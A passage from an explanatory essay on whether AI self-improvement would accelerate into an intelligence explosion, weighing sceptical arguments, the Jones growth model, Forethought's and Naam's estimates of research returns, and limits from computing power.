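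Total output has not taken off in the same way. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. On this theory, the gains from new technology come late because companies first spend years reorganising. Even if that is right, the economy is nowhere near growing by 10% a year, let alone 19%.

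Both sides can find support in these figures. Christiano predicted heavy investment and rising input prices well before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was much more doubtful. I think Christiano did better on that point. But Yudkowsky also predicted that capable AI would barely affect output for a long time, and although AI has become far more capable since 2021, economic growth is still far below the rates in Christiano's test. The figures are also consistent with AI never transforming the economy.

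The result of this test may depend on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose it arrives at the end of 2028 and output doubles within a year. If the world economy grew by its usual 2.8% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 38% in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling first. That seems very unlikely with today's factories and regulators. Progress in AI could therefore be perfectly smooth and the takeoff would still count as fast by Christiano's definition. He saw this problem in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked what would happen to his prediction if everything went crazy in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of its important assumptions would have failed and that he wouldn't put much stock in it any more.

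## The case that self-improvement will not run away

Some people expect a feedback loop in which AI does most of the work of building the next AI, but don't expect an explosion. They doubt the premise missing from Good's argument, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls doubts of this kind "responsible AI scepticism", held by people who accept that AI has improved very quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever brains do. Williams is broadly sympathetic to these sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive.

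Sceptics disagree about what would keep self-improvement from running away. Some point to the difficulty of research, and others to waste inside AI companies, the slowness of the outside world, or cost. Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could approach human level. He disputes only the next claim, that AI's intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

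That would take extraordinary growth. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, and something that doubles every two years takes 20. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that anyone who makes such a claim should give many excellent reasons to believe it, and that showing it is possible isn't enough.

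Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The projections he cites instead show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI to level off too, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch in the shallows, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the US for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s they got less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity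 of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips every two years only by adding far more people and money.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face this problem too, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. Even a small fall in research productivity would become very large after many rounds of self-improvement.

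AI research will probably get harder, but it won't necessarily slow down. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling needed only around 15% more research effort than the one before. Chip companies had to find that extra effort elsewhere, because chips can't do research. AI systems that do AI research would supply some of the extra effort their field needs.

Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the research effort but makes the next doubling 50% harder. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If the next doubling is instead three times as hard, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Figures for drugs and crops can't show which case AI research is closer to, because drugs and crops don't do research.

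Thorstad's point about evidence is strong against Bostrom's 18-month model, but weaker against less extreme forecasts. Williams reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in about three years without any acceleration. Task length isn't a measure of intelligence, but the comparison shows that AI might change enormously in a few years without the kind of growth Thorstad finds implausible.

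Default scepticism has also led to poor forecasts in this field. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks. An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows, just as the tasks AI couldn't do held back the earlier 100-task project. Some parts may have little room for improvement. For example, computer scientists have worked on search algorithms for decades, and the best ones may already be close to the limit. Thorstad adds that physical resource constraints take time to overcome.

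A bottleneck of this kind limits one way of doing the work, and researchers can sometimes find another. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-4 era, accepts that superhuman researchers might learn how to design large models from tests on small ones, which would partly get around the shortage of computers for experiments. Research may also speed up a great deal before it reaches the limit, and even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

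### More agents, more repetition

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought that research on intelligence has a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes up this idea and supports it by quoting a statistic that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since.

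The patent statistic is weak evidence. People invented the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer after the supposed peak, so patents per person can't be a very good measure of progress. Allen's brake applies to understanding, but AI companies have made much of their progress by training models whose inner workings they still can't fully explain.

Lambert, who works on training language models, thinks a runaway loop needs three things: AI must be able to keep improving itself without outside help, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three. He thinks AI will be central to AI development, but that in hindsight progress in these years will look closer to linear than exponential.

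Adding more AI agents brings diminishing returns, partly because agents running similar models tend to come up with similar ideas, and partly because somebody has to direct them. A researcher gains a lot by going from one agent to three or four. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. He wrote in March that a company might have 10,000 AI workers in a data centre, but that it would be nearly impossible to get them all working on one problem.

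Six months later OpenAI did something very similar. About 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). So large numbers of agents can work together on one problem, at least when it suits them. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check a proof with little computing power. Checking an idea in AI research may take an experiment that needs much more, and 10,000 agents would have to share the computers. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

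Repetition alone doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. In the earlier example where output grows with the square root of the workforce, most of the extra effort is wasted, yet the researchers still get through years of work in months. For Lambert to be right, extra agents must at some point add almost nothing. He expects this because he thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

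Lambert also worries that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work overnight to lower a model's error on a test, but users may not find the resulting model any more helpful. Improving a finished model is harder, because a gain in one skill can damage others. He estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty. The best human researchers are good at getting many ideas to work together, which is a different skill from raising one score. When Lambert was a doctoral student, people were very excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

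Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has many scores worth improving. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others would measure more general abilities, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Gains on narrow measures have also carried over to other tasks before. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

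One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work, and that AI companies also need data that captures it. Patel answered with a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly because of better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. That work calls for AI researchers rather than experts in law or medicine, so an AI good at AI research could presumably do it too.

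This is a good answer for the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. It is less convincing for the later stages that Lambert has in mind, where companies try to make that model useful to people. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He still expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks that would produce much more general systems.

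### Automating tasks without speeding up progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits on AI lie outside the AI companies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that invention, product development and adoption move at different speeds. Researchers may invent a method in months, but companies then have to build products with it, test them in real use, and persuade people to change how they work, and the testing limits how fast this can happen. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

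Narayanan applied this view to self-improvement in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. He replied that people were conflating several different things. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress needn't amount to recursive self-improvement, which needn't cause an explosion.

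Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people hoped or feared that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects the same in AI research. He thinks companies will hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and people will do the work in between, which is hard to define but essential.

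He also describes a "production-progress paradox", where individual scientists get more productive while science as a whole advances more slowly. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. Narayanan's argument is less likely than most to be outdated by better AI, because it doesn't rely on current weaknesses in AI's creativity or judgement, which he says could disappear in the near future.

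Slow adoption is a much better reason to expect slow economic change than to expect slow AI progress. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or a sales team. The software precedent is more relevant, since AI research is largely software work, but a better app counts as an improvement only once customers notice it and want it. A training method that gets the same result with half the computing power is useful to the company straight away.

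It is also unclear why people would have to keep doing the work between tasks. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the remaining dispute is whether AI will come to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Theahura knows of no reason why it couldn't. A company could pay to record people doing the work that AI can't yet do, and train AI on the recordings. That might fail for judgements that take years to prove right or wrong, but AI companies can at least try to train AI to manage.

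Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. He suggests that governments regulate fully closed self-improvement loops, and he welcomes a statement from OpenAI that it shouldn't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless and until it can do so safely. But if the bottleneck needs laws and promises to protect it, it can be removed, and a company that feared losing to a rival might remove it. In September, a post on X reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had said AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

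Another version of the argument still applies even if a company does build AI that can improve itself. A system that is brilliant at AI research might still need practice to become good at running a business or negotiating a treaty, and much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Simulations would help only if someone could tell whether the simulated treaty was a good one. Patel replies that better learning algorithms help in every field, as the transformer did. Even so, AI might improve very quickly in fields where it can check its own answers and more slowly in the rest. Some abilities would then explode, but superintelligence would not arrive suddenly.

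### Fast progress at a rising price

The futurist Ramez Naam argues against a runaway process. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and thinks it is already superhuman in some narrow areas. He also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

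Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the case against runaway self-improvement. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of the research process. Each gain in AI capability should therefore speed up research by less than the one before. Accelerating progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. As of September, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

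To illustrate the argument about money, suppose each equal step in capability costs twice as much as the last. Progress looks steady as long as budgets keep doubling, but ten steps raise the cost about a thousandfold. The five largest US technology firms were expected to spend roughly $760 billion on capital investment in 2026. Seven more doublings would bring that to $97 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output. Long before then, progress would have to get cheaper or slow down. Naam suspects that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. Self-improvement would then be real and valuable, but nobody would see progress accelerate.

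The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. According to Smith, they found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had cost more. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Rising costs are a serious problem for a company that has to pay human researchers, but they matter less if research labour itself gets cheaper. Chan and colleagues estimate that a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on its existing computers, which would hugely increase research effort without a matching increase in budget. Past prices may be a poor guide to costs after that change, because they come from a period when people did most of the work. However, cheaper labour would not lower the cost of experiments, and computers for experiments already take much of the money.

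Naam's claim that there was no acceleration looks weaker since METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic, though outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, shortly before the company's stock market debut. Smith adds that METR used Anthropic's internal measure of capability instead of the better-known public one. Even if the estimate is right, Naam could still be right about the future, because a self-improvement loop can speed up progress once without being strong enough to keep speeding it up.

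AI could become hard to manage even if self-improvement does not run away. Smith wrote in an introduction to Naam's essay that AI in 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happens first.

### What 2026 overtook

Sceptical arguments that depended on AI staying weak have done badly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman general intelligence, and that further progress would need new abilities such as memory and exploration, perhaps from something other than language models. It also doubted that training on human writing could take AI past human ability. In mathematics, at least, AI has now gone well beyond what people had managed. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject.

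Lambert's earlier essay *State of play of AI progress* (2025) argued that AI's abilities were still improving in the areas people measured, but not accelerating. That was reasonable at the time, but it no longer fits the software tasks that METR tracks or the progress that Garicano and Imas measured. His point that each further task takes more resources to solve has held up.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* did better when it listed signs of an approaching runaway. One sign was AI moving from routine coding to higher-level work, such as improving training algorithms. The essay called this shift necessary but not sufficient for a takeoff. Salvaggio reports that by May 2026, Anthropic was crediting Claude with 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems. But on the chart Narayanan discussed in September, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on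 a task, was still at zero.

The essay's first sign was how fast AI improves compared with what companies spend on research. Progress that needs exponentially growing budgets would count against a takeoff, because budgets have to level off eventually. The sceptics still have a good case by that standard, because spending has risen so steeply that faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own improvement.

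## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

Most people on both sides of this argument accept that better AI speeds up AI research, and that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. They disagree about which effect is stronger, and so about whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

Most attempts to quantify this start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, as do the two best-known estimates of whether an explosion would follow full automation.

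### The standard model

The model tracks the quality of AI software, S. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, treats software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research just as much. The growth of S depends on:

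1. Research labour, L. More researchers make faster progress.
2. Duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, so the model raises L to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. In the earlier example where output grew with the square root of the workforce, λ is 0.5.
3. Ideas getting harder to find. The model divides by S raised to a power β (beta). If β is 0.25, the same team takes 19% longer over each doubling than over the one before.

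Together these give

*growth rate of S = a × L^λ / S^β*

where *a* is a constant that fits the equation to the current pace. Naam's doubts about swarms of agents amount to a claim that λ is low.

With human researchers, a company can keep up a steady pace only by hiring. Suppose it doubles its workforce. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^λ, and software can then double λ/β times before the bottom has risen by as much. That ratio is the returns to research:

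*r = λ / β*

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2, and each doubling of the workforce produces two doublings of software.

Now let AI do all the research. Better software means more AI researchers on the same computers, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S, and adjusting the constant, gives

*growth rate of S = a × S^(λ − β)*

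Progress speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1, and slows down if λ is smaller. At the threshold, where r is 1, the extra labour cancels out the extra difficulty and software doubles at regular intervals.

Even if research gets harder, r can be above 1, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes. In the earlier example, r is about 1.7 if each doubling of capability makes the next one 50% harder, and about 0.6 if it makes the next one three times as hard.

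A high r isn't enough for an explosion either. The earlier figures for computer chips imply an r of around 5, but chips can't do research.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose that software doubles every three months, and that full automation of AI research makes progress eight times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 11 days. The growth rate then changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β) with every doubling, which means that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Because β equals λ/r, that is the same as 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). If λ is 0.5, the results are:

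| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 times | 2.4 days | 1.9 months |
| 1 | the same | 11 days | 3.8 months |
| 0.7 | 1.16 times | 43 days | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 1.68 times | 3.4 years | 8.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and at the old pace they would have taken 30 months.

The first speed-up matters a lot even when the loop is slowing down. When r is 0.7, progress slows from the first doubling onwards, but it takes 14 doublings to fall back to the old pace. By then software is about 16,000 times better, and the company has reached that point in 16 months instead of 42. Its customers might well call that an explosion, even though progress is slowing in the model.

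A low enough r does end the burst early. When r is 0.4, the company gets four quick doublings in about four months, and then progress becomes slower than it was before automation. This happens because the old pace depended on hiring more people and buying more computers, and in this example the company has stopped doing both.

When r is 2, the equation reaches a singularity, like the one in Chalmers's speed explosion, after about ten weeks. Modellers therefore add a ceiling. Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than these equations suggest, because each round of AI improving AI takes time.

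### How Forethought estimated r

To estimate whether r is above or below 1, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which suggests that r is above 1 and that progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

Davidson and Houlden then asked how fast progress would get and how long the acceleration would last. They started from the best data available, on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjusted that figure of 1.4:

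- up to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to build a smarter model as well as a cheaper one;
- up to 4, to include improvements that come after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting;
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers on which to find new easy ideas;
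- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have got worse by 2030.

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel out, and several of those adjustments are largely guesswork. In the first step, Davidson and Houlden doubled r as a compromise between multiplying it by about 1.7, based on small machine-learning experiments, and by about 2.5, based on studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, their final figure would have been almost exactly 1. Without the first step, it would have been about 0.6.

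They allowed for this uncertainty by letting r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first after full automation.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives a company 900 times as much research labour. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that this would make overall progress between two and 20 times as fast. Their average guess was five times, which implies about ten times for software alone. Asking them about each source of the speed-up separately gave a estimate of about 28 times, and a simple version of the economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden used a lower median of eight, with a range from two to 32, because weaker AI would already have found some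 of the easy improvements.

To estimate how much AI software could improve, they compared AI with the human brain. They put a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 calculations, and guessed that training the first AI that can fully automate AI research might take 10^28. AI training could then become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching how efficiently people learn, give or take a factor of 100.

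Software could also learn more efficiently than a brain. People don't live long enough to learn from all the data their brains could use, they spend little time studying any one subject, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden concluded that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. At recent rates, each factor of ten equals about a year of AI progress.

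This is the least certain part of the calculation, because nobody has seen gains close to that size. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three factors of ten.

The ceiling also affects progress well before software reaches it. Forethought's model lowers r a little with each doubling, until r is zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. In a typical run, progress therefore accelerates at first, then slows while most of the possible improvement is still to come.

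Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs, and got these results:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| Ten years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The field took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's o3. That progress came from both better software and bigger computers. These results hold computing power fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. Matching three years of overall progress then takes about six years' worth of software progress.

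The 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and the 60% chance that r is above 1 refer to different outcomes. A large enough first speed-up can produce three years of progress in one even if r starts slightly below 1. If the first speed-up is only twofold, progress may not accelerate quickly enough to do that, even with r slightly above 1.

These chances also apply only once AI research is fully automated, and don't cover how likely that is by any given date. The scenario includes no pauses for people to check the AI's work or make it safe. It assumes smooth trends, but a completely new kind of AI could make progress much faster, and a dead end could stop it. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

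Their central estimate is of slower progress than in *AI 2027*. They roughly calculate about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that scenario's median forecast. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI or an implausibly high ceiling on progress.

### Naam's calculation

Naam's claim that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself is much more sceptical. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies together three links:

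1. How much software improves when research effort grows. AI software has become roughly three times as efficient each year, while AI companies' staff and computing power have each grown about threefold. A doubling of effort has therefore gone with about one doubling of software.
2. How much better software improves AI's capabilities. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
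3. How much each of those points adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of software must be enough to produce the next doubling. At the rate in the first link, those points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

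Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

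That is below the threshold, although on these numbers the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger to reach it. Anthropic's figure is probably much too high, because it comes from people's own estimates and engineering is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the gap is close to the one Naam describes.

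The result also depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used the estimate of threefold a year, but they also list one of tenfold a year that covers later stages of training as well. This table uses their formula to show how many times stronger the loop would need to be under each assumption:

| Productivity gain from AI | Software improves threefold a year | Software improves tenfold a year |
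|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | already strong enough |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 3.5 |

Naam's range is plausible, but so are much smaller gaps. The tenfold column may be too generous, because research effort has probably been growing faster lately too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort to get faster progress, the return on that effort may be no better than before.

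In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists who built the model, called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several reasons an acceleration might fade but found none overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a rapid, lasting acceleration.

Naam has since found better support for his view that AI contributes less to research than benchmarks suggest. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared new data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times the actual figure at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

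This is good evidence that researchers still have to do a lot of the work themselves, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they didn't. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel thinks AI research is like this too. If so, the average gain since early 2025 is a poor guide to the gain from the next few models.

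Cunningham and colleagues also expect the third link to keep getting stronger. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The link could cross the threshold even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find are fairly similar, though Forethought and Naam seem to disagree about whether it is happening too quickly. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4 doublings of software for each doubling of researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues used about one for each doubling of research effort. The larger difference is in how much research labour better software provides.

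In Forethought's scenario, AI has replaced every researcher, so doubling the quality of software doubles the research labour by definition. In the economists' calibration, people still do much of the work, so at 9% per point, doubling the quality of software raises research effort by a little under 50%.

Naam's figure is therefore evidence that the loop couldn't sustain itself in 2026. He wants to know whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but we can't tell that just from a measurement made when research was only partly automated. In the earlier example of a project with 100 tasks, most of the speed-up came from automating the last few. If AI research is like that, the loop will be weak for most of the way to full automation and then become much stronger.

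Forethought's approach has the opposite problem, because it assumes that AI can do every task. If AI can't do a few important tasks, the speed-up that starts the scenario may never happen. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that full automation is further away than benchmark scores imply.

The returns might also change during the explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The training run still costs just over half as much as before, and making that process even cheaper will hardly reduce the total. Some improvements are also limited. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

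An acceleration could also be narrow, if AI improved mainly in fields where it can check its own answers. The economists think this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, r could be above 1 for software while superintelligence was still far off.

### What experiments could settle

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the existing data couldn't settle the question. They made their own estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1, but so uncertain that the true values could easily be below 1.

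Part of the problem is measuring research effort. One of their measures was the number of published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, the shortcuts between layers in language models were largely inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and computers inside AI companies misses the academic research they build on. If the effort they missed grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true r would be higher than their estimate.

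Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power. They got just under 1, or about 0.3 if computing power for experiments stops growing. Forethought lowered r by only a quarter to account for the same limit, so the size of this reduction can determine whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold.

The model also has problems that better measurements wouldn't fix. Jones designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas full automation might increase research labour hundreds of times almost overnight. The model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can plan the next.

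Most versions of the model also treat smarter AI as equivalent to more AI. A million copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to AI research, while one system with better ideas than any human might contribute a lot. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given increase in intelligence is worth, and a wrong guess could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want AI researchers to run experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much it affects what they discover. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI could find many improvements without much more computing power.

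Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials to measure how much more researchers get done with a more capable model. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The companies could also publish how they divide their research spending and how many technical advances come from AI.

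Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to make progress on the question, but doubt that experiments would settle it. Only a few companies can afford to test an idea in a training run as large as those for the best AI models, and forecasts based on good measurements can still be misleading if the model used to make them is wrong.

Smaller experiments can still help. Patel and Jerry Han's study measured how much software progress comes from better data, which Ho and Whitfill wanted to know. Patel says the study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000.

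They found that data mattered more than model design. Ho and Whitfill had said that a large role for data might make an intelligence explosion less likely, because AI might struggle to produce the data it needs, but Patel thinks AI could produce it. A direct test would be to have AI agents improve a training dataset without human help and measure whether each further gain took more or less effort than the last.

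## Do computing power and development time limit the speed?

Even if better AI speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down, a company still needs computers to test its ideas and time to train each new model. It can run more copies of its AI researchers on the computers it has, but that doesn't give it more chips. Extra copies also don't make a three-month training run finish sooner. These limits matter most for the fastest forecasts, because over several years a company can buy more computers and a delay of a few months makes little difference.

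### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many new ideas by training models with them, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training runs for its products. They also cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the supply would grow by only about 35% during three months of rapid progress, while better software could multiply the AI workforce many times over.

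How much this matters depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. Fruit pickers and harvesting machines are substitutes, because a farm with too few machines can hire more pickers and still bring in the crop. Taxi drivers and taxis are complements, because drivers need cars to carry passengers. A firm with ten taxis can carry more passengers by hiring drivers for the night shift, but once every taxi is in use day and night, hiring more drivers doesn't help.

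In AI research, labour can replace computing power if careful thinking lets researchers learn as much from fewer experiments. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, however well thought out it is, labour and computing power are complements.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much buyers change their mix of two things when the relative price changes. If computing power gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

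In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover only 27 company-years because some of the companies are young. For each company-year, Whitfill and Wu compared average pay with the cost of renting computing power, and the number of staff with the amount of computing power available for research.

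Two ways of measuring computing power gave opposite answers. When it was measured as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily substitute for each other. When it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

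The same spending can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. That looks like strong substitution, with an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's largest models also need 100 times as much computing power as before. An experiment close to that size now costs ten times as much relative to pay. If the company still runs the same number of them per researcher despite the higher price, the elasticity is zero. Which figure is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

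If the elasticity is below 1, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that a software explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as research goes on. They think this is implausible because, if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

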